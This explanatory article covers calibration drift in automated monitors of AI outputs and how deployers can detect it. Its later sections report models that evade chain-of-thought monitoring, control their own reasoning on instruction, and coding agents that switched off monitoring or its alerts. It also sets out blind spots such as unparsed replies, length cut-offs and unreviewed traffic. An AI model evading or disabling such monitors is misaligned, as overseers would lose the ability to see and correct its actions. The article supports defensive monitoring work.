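# Calibration drift in automated monitors of AI outputs and how to detect it

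## How a monitor can lose accuracy while its output looks normal

A monitor is an automated system that scores or flags the outputs, actions or reasoning of another AI system, called the monitored system. Developers use monitors because a deployed model can produce far more text in a day than people could read, and some of that text, such as instructions for making a weapon or someone's private data, should not reach users. The monitor reads all the text, and the developer blocks the flagged outputs or sends them to human reviewers.

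Calibration drift is a change over time in the relation between a monitor's outputs and the correct labels. It can happen because the traffic changed or because the monitor did, and it may not show up on a dashboard. A monitor can miss half the violations while its scores look normal and its daily number of flags stays about the same as last month.

### Three monitors

A safety classifier is a model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. Meta's Llama-Guard-3 is a fine-tuned language model that classifies a prompt and its response together. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) study it in the usual setup, where an application submits every prompt-response pair to the classifier and passes or blocks the pair based on the verdict. Because there is no agreed formal definition of safety, they count a verdict as wrong when it conflicts with the deployer's written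 policy. Below, "violation" likewise means an output that breaks the deployer's policy.

An activation probe is a much smaller monitor. It is a simple classifier, often plain logistic regression, that takes as input a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence for Anthropic's Claude models that uses a probe as its first layer against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In a month-long trial on production traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second, larger classifier, and the two layers together flagged 0.05% of queries.

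An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score outputs against written criteria, usually with an explanation. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested judges that score machine-learning research proposals against a rubric. This is research evaluation rather than safety work, but it uses the same kind of judge. A third party often runs the judge, and *Who Drifted* (2026) warns that a new version or an edit to the judge's prompt can change scores without notice.

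### From scores to flags

Most monitors produce a score that should rise with the likelihood or seriousness of a violation. The deployer picks an operating threshold, and the monitor flags every output that scores at or above it. Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so choosing a threshold means trading missed violations against unnecessary reviews. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are violations, and it depends on the traffic rather than the monitor.

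Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 outputs a day, of which 100 are violations (a base rate of 0.1%). It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other outputs.

Accuracy, the share of outputs the monitor classifies correctly, is close to useless for judging the monitor at this base rate. The monitor is right on 98.99% of outputs, while one that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9%.

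A better-regarded summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable output, so it measures how well the scores rank outputs, regardless of threshold. But a deployed monitor runs at one threshold, usually one that keeps false flags rare. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state, finds that AUROC does not indicate protection at the low false-positive rates that user-facing systems need. The paper recommends measuring recall at a strict false-positive limit, separately for each family of attacks, along with the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

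### Two meanings of calibration

People who work on monitors use the word "calibration" for two different things.

In machine learning, calibration usually means score calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a monitor scores a batch of outputs at 0.8, then 80% of them should turn out to be violations. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Sandoval and Topcu trained probes to estimate the chance that a classifier's verdict is wrong, and their probes had an expected calibration error of 0.011 to 0.014, so the stated probabilities were off by a little over one percentage point on average. Small samples make such figures unreliable. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster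 and found that with ten observations it could look overconfident or overcautious by chance.

The older meaning of calibration comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines it as a two-step operation. The first step establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of measurement standards, including the uncertainty in both. The second step uses that relation to turn a later reading into a measurement result. For example, if a scale reads 1.02 kg for a certified one-kilogram mass, the user records the reading and corrects later ones accordingly.

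For a monitor, AI outputs with trusted labels take the place of the certified mass. The baseline calibration is the relation between the monitor's outputs and those labels, recorded when the deployer accepted the monitor for use. In the example, it would include the fact that the monitor flagged 90% of violations and 1% of other outputs at that threshold.

A monitor can have either kind of calibration without the other. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 does not output probabilities, so score calibration does not apply to it, but a deployer can still record how often it gives known violations an 8 or more. Conversely, suppose a monitor gave every one of the 100,000 outputs a score of 0.001. Since one output in a thousand is a violation, its score calibration would be perfect, but it would be useless because it could not distinguish violations from other outputs.

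The vocabulary has two warnings that carry over well. Calibration is not adjustment: to record that a scale reads 1.02 is one act, and to turn the screw until it reads 1.00 is another. Nor is calibration the same as verification, which JCGM defines as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". A calibration yields a relation. A verification yields a yes or a no, and it needs a requirement that somebody wrote down beforehand, such as "recall of at least 85% at this threshold". Valentin complains of the same gap in machine learning, where most calibration measures produce a continuous score that a person then has to judge, while a deployment specification needs pass or fail with a known rate of false rejections. (These definitions come from the third edition of the vocabulary. The draft fourth edition that ISO (2026) circulated for a vote from April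 to July keeps calibration and verification as separate entries.)

Metrologists define drift more narrowly. JCGM's entry *4.21 instrumental drift* covers changes in readings over time that come from the instrument itself, not from changes in the thing measured. A classifier with frozen weights cannot drift in that sense, but its calibration can still drift if users start to send it text that it classifies less accurately.

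That broader usage is well established in medicine, where "calibration drift" describes how prediction models lose calibration as they age. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, built models with seven different methods to test whether the method affects how calibration decays as the patient population shifts. Another study led by Davis, which *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises, developed models of acute kidney injury on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and followed them up to 2012. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with a c-statistic (the clinical name for AUROC) of roughly 0.75. But they increasingly overestimated the risk, while the real incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A starker case in the same paper is EuroSCORE, which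 predicts the risk of death in heart surgery. In British and Irish data that began in 2001, its average prediction was 5.6% when actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%.

The hospital researchers had a large advantage because patients' outcomes were recorded regardless of what the model predicted, whereas nobody routinely records the true label of an output that a monitor passed.

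### The same number of flags

On an average day, the healthy monitor in the example raises 90 true flags (90% of 100) and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900), for a total of 1,089. Because more than nine in ten flags are false even when the monitor works properly, a large drop in true flags may barely change the total. The table shows how the total responds to different changes.

| Situation | Violations | True flags | False flags | All flags | Missed violations |
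|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy monitor | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 10 |
| Recall falls to 45% | 100 | 45 | 999 | 1,044 | 55 |
| Recall falls to 45%, false-positive rate rises to 1.045% | 100 | 45 | 1,044 | 1,089 | 55 |
| Healthy monitor, half as many violations | 50 | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 5 |

In the second row, recall has halved. The monitor now misses 55 violations a day instead of 10, but the total number of flags has fallen by only 4%. If flags arrive independently, chance alone moves the daily total with a standard deviation of about 33, roughly the square root of 1,089. A fall of 45 is 1.4 standard deviations, and a monitor whose recall had not changed would have a total that low about one day in twelve. Real traffic also varies with weekends, product launches and new customers, which makes the fall harder to notice. Even a monitor that caught no violations would raise 999 flags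 a day, only 8% below normal.

Averaging the counts over a month would clearly reveal the shortfall of 45 flags a day, provided that nothing else had changed. In the third row, however, the false-positive rate has also risen slightly, from 1% to 1.045%, and the 45 extra false flags exactly replace the 45 lost true ones. The total is again 1,089, so averaging cannot reveal the loss.

The people who review the flags would find 45 real violations a day, down from 90, and they might well raise the alarm. But they would also find 45 real violations among about 1,045 flags in the fourth row, where the monitor is fine and the monitored system produces half as many violations, perhaps because its developer improved it. The less accurate monitor passes 55 violations and the working one passes 5, but the reviewers never see the outputs that the monitor passes.

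Sandoval and Topcu note that when any classifier misses harmful content, that content is counted as passed traffic and the block count does not change. Errors in their experiments were mostly of this kind. They tested Llama-Guard-3 on ten categories of harmful material mixed with harmless items. The rate of missed unsafe items was between 0.105 and 0.409, depending on the category, while the rate of wrongful blocks never exceeded 0.070. These were simulated campaigns built from an existing dataset, so the exact rates may not be typical of live traffic.

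The average score is no better than the flag count at detecting lost accuracy. If the scores of all 100 violations in the example dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, at most thresholds the monitor would miss all of them, but the average over the day's 100,000 outputs would fall by only 0.0008. Uptime and error rates show only that the software ran.

An LLM judge can also keep writing plausible explanations after its scores stop being informative, so spot-checking the explanations can give false reassurance. Zhang and Yang had two successive versions of the open-weight model Mistral-Small score the same research proposals. The newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Yet all 252 responses that they checked for format parsed correctly, the responses were of ordinary length, and each included a rationale specific to its proposal. The model could still list defects in a way that distinguished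 sound proposals from flawed ones, and failed only at turning its assessment into a score.

A simple histogram of the scores would have caught that failure. Output statistics are easy to compute and catch large failures, so they are worth keeping, but a change in them is also ambiguous. In the same study, a new version of another model, Qwen, became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations but better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. The gap between its scores for the two widened from 1.88 to 3.17 in standardised units, and the old version had been underrating the sound ones. Anyone watching only the average score would have suspected a decline in accuracy. Zhang and Yang could tell that the model had improved only because they had proposals of known quality.

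Flag counts, average scores, uptime and fluent explanations all describe the monitor's output. Accuracy depends on whether that output matches the correct labels, so the output alone cannot establish it.

### Second-order verification

The monitor does first-order checking, which means it checks the monitored system. Second-order verification means checking the monitor itself against evidence that it did not produce. A log of the monitor's flags is not such evidence. Human verdicts on flagged outputs only partly qualify, because people supplied the labels but the monitor selected which outputs they saw.

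Four kinds of evidence can qualify:

- Reference labels. The deployer keeps a reference set, a collection of outputs with trusted labels, apart from everything used to build the monitor, and runs the monitor on it. Since the right answers are known, recall and the false-positive rate follow by counting. On such material Zhang and Yang saw the Mistral judge's separation of sound from flawed proposals shrink from 0.73 to 0.24.
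- Audits of live traffic, in which people independently review a random sample of the outputs that the monitor passed.
- Planted cases, which are known violations that the deployer inserts into the monitored stream to see whether the monitor catches them.
- Independent checkers, such as a second monitor of a different design or a separate team of reviewers. They help only to the extent that they fail on different items. Two checkers with correlated errors, meaning mistakes that both tend to make on the same outputs, will agree with each other and both be wrong.

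None of this evidence is perfect, including the reference labels. Sandoval and Topcu got their labels from an LLM judge that applied the written policy, and compared them with human annotations on two datasets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.838 on one dataset and 0.766 on the other. That is good, but the judge and the humans still disagreed on a fair number of outputs, and a monitor that matched the judge on every item would disagree with the humans on those same outputs.

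## What can change a monitor's calibration

A monitor's calibration can change when its outputs or the correct labels change. A deployer may replace the model that does the scoring or edit its prompt. Users may send different requests, or the monitored system may start to write in a way that the monitor judges less accurately. The policy may change, so that verdicts that used to be correct no longer are. Some outputs may also stop reaching the monitor, which then protects less of the traffic than its accuracy suggests.

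### A new model behind the monitor

A deployer might replace a monitor's model because a better or cheaper one has come out, or because the provider has withdrawn the old one. If a third party runs the model, the weights can change while the name in the deployer's code stays the same. The new model returns scores on the same scale, and its explanations read as well as the old model's. In Zhang and Yang's tests, accuracy went down with one such update and up with another.

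Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured what happens when a newer judge takes over an old task. Their judges read two answers to a question and pick the better one. The answers came from nine language models. The older, weaker ones solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems on a single attempt, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42–50%. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so every verdict could be marked right or wrong. The researchers trained nine judges on the older models' answers, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods, and nine counterparts on the newer models' answers.

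On the older models' answers, the newer judges scored between 3.3 percentage points below and 2.1 points above the judges they would replace. Singh and colleagues consider that a minimal loss. But each new judge had the same base model and training method as the old one and differed only in its training data. Switching to another provider's model is a bigger change, and these results don't show how large its effect could be.

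Even a change of a few points can matter for a safety monitor. If recall in the running example fell by 3.3 points, from 90% to 86.7%, the monitor would miss about 13 violations a day instead of 10, a third more. Overall recall can also stay the same while the kinds of violations missed change. For example, it would still be 90% if the old model missed ten privacy leaks a day and the new one missed ten sets of weapon instructions.

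If the number of flags jumps after a switch to a new monitor model, the team may move the threshold until the volume returns to normal. This restores the reviewers' usual workload but removes the one visible sign that something changed. If the new model is worse at ranking outputs, the threshold that restores the usual 1,089 flags a day might give 70 true flags and 1,019 false ones, with no change on the dashboard.

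To see the change, the deployer needs a record of the exact model version behind every score, and both models' scores on the same reference set. Providers may remove the old version, so it is safest to run the comparison before the switch.

### Edits to the prompt, parser, threshold or length limit

Besides the model, an LLM judge has a prompt that contains the criteria, a parser (the code that extracts a verdict from the model's reply), a threshold, and a limit on how much text the model reads. Engineers can change any of these in a minute. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 workshop paper, notes that teams routinely edit prompts and often treat the edits as tidying that doesn't affect function.

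The paper tested this by scoring the same saved model outputs under different versions of the judge's prompt. In one comparison, ChatGPT scored eight outputs from Google's Gemini models. Under the first version of the prompt, all eight failed the structure requirement and the average total was 0 out of 10. Under the second, none failed and the average was 8. Under the third, the average was 10. Since the outputs didn't change, the difference came entirely from the prompt. Eight outputs are too few to show how large such changes usually are, but they show that editing the judge's prompt can move the same outputs from the lowest score to the highest.

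A second comparison varied the prompt given to the models under evaluation. When the prompt only implied the required format, structural failures rose from 8 of 48 scorings to 34 of 48, and the average total fell from 7.69 to 2.75. An LLM judge also has to reply in a fixed format, so a similar edit to its prompt could produce replies that the parser cannot read. If the parser treats an unreadable reply as "no violation", the monitor will pass the output unchecked, and the software may report no error.

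A length limit can do similar damage. Suppose an engineer saves money by having the monitor read less of each output, and 30 of the day's 100 violations occur after the cut-off, in long outputs that make up 2% of traffic. The monitor catches 90% of the remaining 70, so true flags fall from 90 to 63. If long outputs draw false flags at the same rate as short ones, the monitor loses at most 20 of its 999 false flags. Total flags fall from 1,089 to between 1,042 and 1,062, a drop within or close to ordinary daily variation.

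A prompt can also fit one model better than another. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitors. According to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna. It acknowledged that part of this lead arose because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. OpenAI did not publish the detection rates, so readers can't tell how large that part was. The same problem arises when a deployer replaces a monitor's model but keeps the prompt tuned for the old one. A more capable model could then make a worse monitor until someone rewrites the prompt, and a test with the old prompt would measure the model and prompt together rather than the model alone.

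The deployer should keep a dated version of every component and attach the version numbers to each score. The deployer should also count the replies that the parser could not read and the outputs that the length limit cut short, since neither number appears in the flag total. Saved outputs let the deployer score the same material under the old and new settings. An average that spans an edit combines scores from what are effectively two different monitors. *Prompt-Level Drift* recommends fixing prompt and judge versions and never pooling scores across judge versions.

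### Different traffic

A frozen monitor can lose accuracy when the mix of outputs it checks changes. Its recall is an average over many kinds of violation, some of which it catches more often than others. Suppose that 90 of the 100 daily violations in the example are in English and 10 are in another language, and that the monitor catches 95% of the English ones and 45% of the others. It catches 85.5 plus 4.5, which matches the example's total of 90. If a product launch abroad shifts the split to 50 and 50, the monitor catches 47.5 plus 22.5, or 70. Its recall within each language is unchanged, and the flag total drops by only 20, well within one standard deviation of daily noise.

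A change in the base rate can make a monitor's scores miscalibrated even when violations look the same as before and recall and the false-positive rate don't change. Suppose 80% of outputs scored 0.8 used to be violations, which is odds of four to one. If the number of violations halves, the odds fall to two to one, so only about 67% of those outputs are now violations. Anyone who reads the scores as probabilities will overestimate the risk, even though the monitor distinguishes violations from other outputs as well as before.

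Singh and colleagues found that judges can be less accurate on questions that weren't in their training data. They compared each judge's accuracy on new answers to questions from its training data with its accuracy on new answers to questions it had never seen. On the maths problems, accuracy was lower for the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. The judges built on the largest of the three base models lost the most accuracy under each training method. All the questions came from the same collection, so the judges did worse even though the subject and difficulty hadn't changed. A deployer who tests a monitor on prompts that resemble its training data may therefore overestimate how well it will do on live traffic.

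Some users also adapt to the monitor. People who want forbidden outputs will repeat whatever got through last time, so traffic tends to shift towards requests the monitor misses. This is one reason *Beyond AUROC* recommends measuring recall separately for each family of attacks.

To detect a traffic change, the deployer needs a record of the traffic from when the monitor was accepted for use. A breakdown by language, customer, type of task and length is easy to keep. If the baseline also has recall for each group, the deployer can roughly forecast the new overall recall when the mix shifts, as in the calculation above. That forecast fails for kinds of output that the baseline never included, which need a fresh labelled sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that changing users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models, and suggests running different models on a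 fixed set of real conversations.

### A monitored system that is harder to read

Developers replace the monitored system every few months, and a monitor tuned on the old system's outputs may do worse on the new one's. Singh and colleagues trained nine judges on older models' answers, and all nine lost accuracy on newer models' maths answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The loss could mean that better models make mistakes that are harder to spot, or that the judge's training was out of date. Retraining on newer answers helps to distinguish these explanations. One judge lost 5.5 points, but a counterpart trained on newer answers scored 7.0 points higher than it on the same material, so outdated training can account for the whole loss. Another judge with the same base model but a different training method lost 4.1 points, and newer training data recovered only 0.3. Further training on newer answers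 also helped the three old judges that received it, reducing their losses from between 1.6 and 5.5 points to between 0.4 and 2.9.

The problem is worse for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many language models write before they answer or act. A plan to cheat on a task may appear only there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitorability can fail either because the reasoning leaves out the relevant information or because it includes that information in a form the monitor cannot understand.

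OpenAI measures monitorability by multiplying the true-positive rate, or recall, by the true-negative rate, which is the share of acceptable outputs that the monitor doesn't flag. The monitor in the example scores 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.891. A monitor that flags outputs at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. A monitor that never flags anything scores 0, although its accuracy in the example was 99.9%. *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's paper on the measure, found that monitors performed better when they had full access to a model's outputs.

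Recent OpenAI models have become harder to monitor. One test of this is controllability, or how often a model can follow an instruction about its own reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. Developers want a low rate, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. In March 2026 the rates were reassuringly low. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time, and that a study of more than 13 leading models found rates below 10% for most.

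That changed within months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on more than 13,000 tasks. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-5.5 Thinking altered its reasoning as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. GPT-5.4's 0.3% is not comparable with these figures because it applied to longer reasoning, which is harder for models to control.

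The only result for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is qualitative. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that this version evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He adds that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts.

Controllability is indirect evidence, though. According to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra attributed the loss of readable reasoning to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater capability. In some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. So a jump from 16.1% to 60.9% is a good reason to retest the monitor, but it does not measure how many violations the monitor now misses.

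Direct measurements of monitorability can mislead too. In some of the tests that Guan and colleagues describe, a model attempts each problem 30 times with a prompt that encourages bad behaviour and 30 times without it, and the monitor is scored on whether it notices the difference. If the prompt has no effect, bad behaviour will still look more common with it on about half of the problems, by chance. The monitor is then penalised for missing an effect that doesn't exist. This produced an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run, in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Guan and colleagues now use some of the attempts to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to score the monitor. They report no result if fewer than 10% of problems show a real effect, as happened in the later stages of that run.

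A system that is harder to read can look better behaved on a dashboard. According to Financial Express, Astra drew roughly half as many higher-severity misalignment flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may really misbehave less, or the monitor may catch a smaller share of its misbehaviour. A monitor can also make a system look worse than it is. *GPT 5.5*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that some kinds of failure appeared to rise with GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI thought the monitor's false-positive rate might differ between models. The post reasonably recommends assuming the worse explanation until somebody investigates.

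An activation probe is trained on the activations of one particular model, and further training of that model changes those activations. The old probe will still return a score for every output of the new model, but a given score may no longer mean what it did before.

To settle these questions, the deployer needs the monitor's results on a set of labelled outputs, including known violations, from each version of the monitored system. The old version's results cannot replace results on the new version's outputs.

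### A different standard for violations

The correct label for an output depends on a policy, and people rewrite policies. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of the 100 violations that a system produces each day. The deployer then decides that certain medical advice, previously acceptable, is a violation, and the system produces 25 such outputs a day. The monitor still follows the old rules, so it flags only about 1% of them, the same rate at which it flags other acceptable outputs. It now catches about 90 of 125 violations, so its recall has fallen from 90% to 72%, although none of its scores or flags have changed.

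A test on the reference set would miss this as well. The labels in the set follow the old policy, so the monitor would again catch 90% of the listed violations and pass. The deployer has to relabel the set under the new policy before the test can detect the problem.

The standard reviewers apply can also change while the written policy stays the same. Reviewers may get stricter after a public scandal or more lenient after months of seeing the same borderline material, and new reviewers may read an ambiguous sentence differently from the people they replaced. The monitor's measured recall then rises or falls because the reviewers' labels have changed, even though the monitor and the traffic have not.

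When an LLM judge supplies the reference labels, as it did for Sandoval and Topcu, changing the judge model or editing its prompt can also shift the standard the monitor is measured against. The prompt that moved the scores of eight identical outputs from 0 to 10 would have changed eight reference labels in the same way.

Recording the policy version and date for every label shows whether the monitor and the reference set follow the same rules. Current reviewers can also relabel a batch of old items without seeing the earlier verdicts. If they disagree with the old labels more than the original reviewers disagreed with one another, the labeling standard has probably changed.

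### Missing outputs and unseen alerts

A monitor can stay just as accurate on the outputs it reads but catch fewer violations because it reads fewer outputs. Suppose a software update sends 10% of the example's traffic around the monitor. The monitor then reads 90,000 outputs and raises about 980 flags, of which 81 are true. Someone might notice that the total number of flags has dropped by a tenth, but many dashboards show the flag rate per output read, which is still 1.089%. The monitor would also still score 90% on the reference set, while its recall across all traffic would be 81%, or lower if the traffic it missed contained more than 10% of the violations.

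Estimates of monitoring coverage can be far off, as figures for OpenAI's internal coding agents show. In March 2026, IT Brief Australia reported that less than 0.1% of traffic remained unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. Later that year, the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the monitoring. Diario TI reports that they found around 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first described known exceptions and the second came from a fault in traffic that was supposed to be covered. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems the testers found.

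In October 2026, OpenAI also disclosed cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work had switched off monitoring or its alerts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

A monitor can give a violation a high score and flag it, but the alert may still not reach a person in time. The monitor's own log won't show this failure. False alarms make it more likely, because nobody wants to be woken for each one. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from running round-the-clock alerts on all its workloads. Only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Most other alerts wait for working hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic are off.

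The deployer can find missing outputs by comparing the number of outputs the monitored system produced with the number the monitor scored. The first number must come from the system that serves the outputs, since the monitor cannot count what it never received. To check alerts, the deployer can send a test flag through the normal route and record when a named person responds.

### Telling the sources apart

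These changes often happen together. Releasing a new monitored system brings new users and new kinds of task, and developers may find it convenient to upgrade the monitor or revise the policy in the same week. If recall has fallen by the end of the month, they will need a dated record of each change to work out which one was responsible.

| Source of drift | What can still look normal | Record that reveals it |
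|---|---|---|
| New model behind the monitor | Score range, explanations, and the number of flags once someone has adjusted the threshold | Exact model version for each score; old and new models' scores on the same reference set |
| Edited prompt, parser, threshold or length limit | Uptime, error rate, daily flag total | Dated version of each component; counts of unreadable replies and shortened outputs; saved outputs scored under both settings |
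| Different traffic | Daily flag total, recall within each group | Traffic breakdown by group; baseline recall for each group; fresh labelled sample |
| Monitored system harder to read | A fall in flags that looks like better behaviour | Labelled outputs from each new version, with the monitor's results |
| Different policy or labelling standard | Every score and flag, and the result on the old reference labels | Policy version for each label; old items labelled again by current reviewers |
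| Missing outputs or unseen alerts | Flag rate per output read, recall on the reference set, the monitor's own log | Count of outputs produced against outputs scored; response times to test alerts |

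## Recording the baseline and building a reference set

Most ways of detecting drift compare a monitor's current results with its earlier ones. This requires a record of the results from when the monitor went into use, along with every setting that produced them.

### The baseline record

The record should let another engineer rebuild the monitor and get nearly the same scores on the same items. It needs:

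- the exact identifier of the model, the provider that serves it and the dates of the test
- the full prompt, including any examples in it, and the parser's code
- the operating threshold and the reason for choosing it
- the preprocessing, meaning what text the monitor receives and where the software cuts long text
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random a model's replies are), the number of calls per output and the rule for combining them
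- the raw score for every reference item
- recall and the false-positive rate for each category of violation, with the counts behind them

For a category such as weapon instructions, the false-positive rate should come from acceptable outputs on neighbouring subjects, such as chemistry homework.

The record should also include settings that look trivial. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested LLM judges on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change airline bookings or shop orders. The main judge gave two verdicts per conversation, and a tie counted as a pass. The software also removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. Of the 120 conversations that people also labelled, 57 exceeded the length limits. Im reran the judge on the full text and recounted the ties as failures, and neither change made much difference.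 These settings might matter more with another judge, but nobody could check that without a record of them.

The raw scores matter because recall can stay the same while the monitor misses different violations. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes tracking the share of outcomes that change between versions. It treats a change as a reason to inspect the affected items, since the new verdicts may be better. Raw scores also let the deployer recalculate old results after a threshold change or label correction.

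An unchanged LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same item, so the baseline should include at least two runs on the whole set. Im's judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 1.8% of conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If 3% of a monitor's verdicts normally change between runs, a later test with 3% changed verdicts is not evidence of drift.

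### What a pinned version fixes

Providers often offer a model under two kinds of name. An alias such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever version the provider currently serves, while a snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is supposed to stay the same. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, includes reliance on an alias. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek moved the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. A monitor built on that alias would have needed a new baseline after each release.

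Pinning the monitor to a snapshot prevents that kind of change, but the provider can still alter the software around the model, such as its safety filters or the code that routes requests. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put matched questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August, under an identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed. The effect of answer order on the model's replies shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, and the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. The effect of changing the verb in the question stayed at −0.273. The estimate of the change in the order effect is imprecise because it rests on 11 groups of questions, and the paper could not identify the cause. But a summary score that depended on the verb effect would have shown no change, which is a good reason to record results by category.

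Customers also have to take the provider's word for which model they are using. All nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None let an outsider verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety evaluation. Better verification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a fingerprint computed from its files, so a customer can check later that the files have not changed. A deployer that runs an open-weight monitor on its own machines can compute such a hash itself. It should also record the inference software and numerical precision, which can affect the scores.

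Some providers return log probabilities, the numbers from which a model samples each word. These are worth saving with the baseline because *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) showed that they can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. To tell whether a change made the monitor better or worse, the deployer also needs items with known answers.

### Choosing the items

A random sample of traffic makes a poor reference set on its own. In the running example, 10,000 random outputs would contain about 10 violations, too few to divide among several categories. It is more practical to draw the acceptable items at random from live traffic and collect the violations separately. Violations can come from past incidents, user complaints and red-team exercises, in which testers provoke bad outputs. Specialists can write examples for dangerous categories that have never occurred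 in live use.

The monitor's own past flags are the easiest source of violations, but also the most misleading. A reference set built only from them would put the monitor's recall at 100%, because it would include no violations the monitor had missed.

Each category needs enough items to give a usable result, so the proportions in the set will differ from those in the traffic. The deployer can correct for this by weighting the items. Im drew the 120 labelled conversations in fixed numbers from different groups and weighted each by the number of conversations it represented. The monitor described earlier did worse in other languages than in English. A set with equal numbers of English and non-English items would give it a recall of 70%, and weights that match the real mix would give the true 90%.

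The set should also include outputs that score close to the operating threshold, because a small change in the monitor will usually flip their verdicts first. These outputs need to stay separate from the random sample. If the monitor flags 10 of 1,000 random acceptable outputs and 100 of 200 picked for being near the threshold, pooling them would give a false-positive rate of 9.2% for a monitor whose real rate is 1%.

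Difficult items also tend to have worse labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image-recognition tests built from pictures that models got wrong. In one of them, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers, compared with an error rate of 11.1% in ImageNet itself. Not every such test has this problem, since ImageNet-A had an error rate of about 10%. But when a monitor fails on an item, the label may be wrong, so borderline items deserve the most careful labelling.

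### Labelling the items

At least two people should label every item independently, using the written policy. They should see what a careful reviewer would need and nothing that hints at the expected answer. Im's two annotators saw the policy, the conversation and the agent's changes to the database, but no automated verdicts or answer key. They then met to settle the 62 conversations they had disagreed on, wrote down a reason for each final label and kept the original labels. The annotators were Im and a colleague, so they may have shared assumptions that outsiders would have questioned.

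*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu et al., 2026) illustrates what can go wrong without blinding. Two language models checked news summaries for claims the source article did not support. Two adjudicators then reviewed cases where the models and the original human label did not all agree. On a dataset of 235 summaries, the new labels raised the models' measured accuracy by 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points. When both models contradicted the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time.

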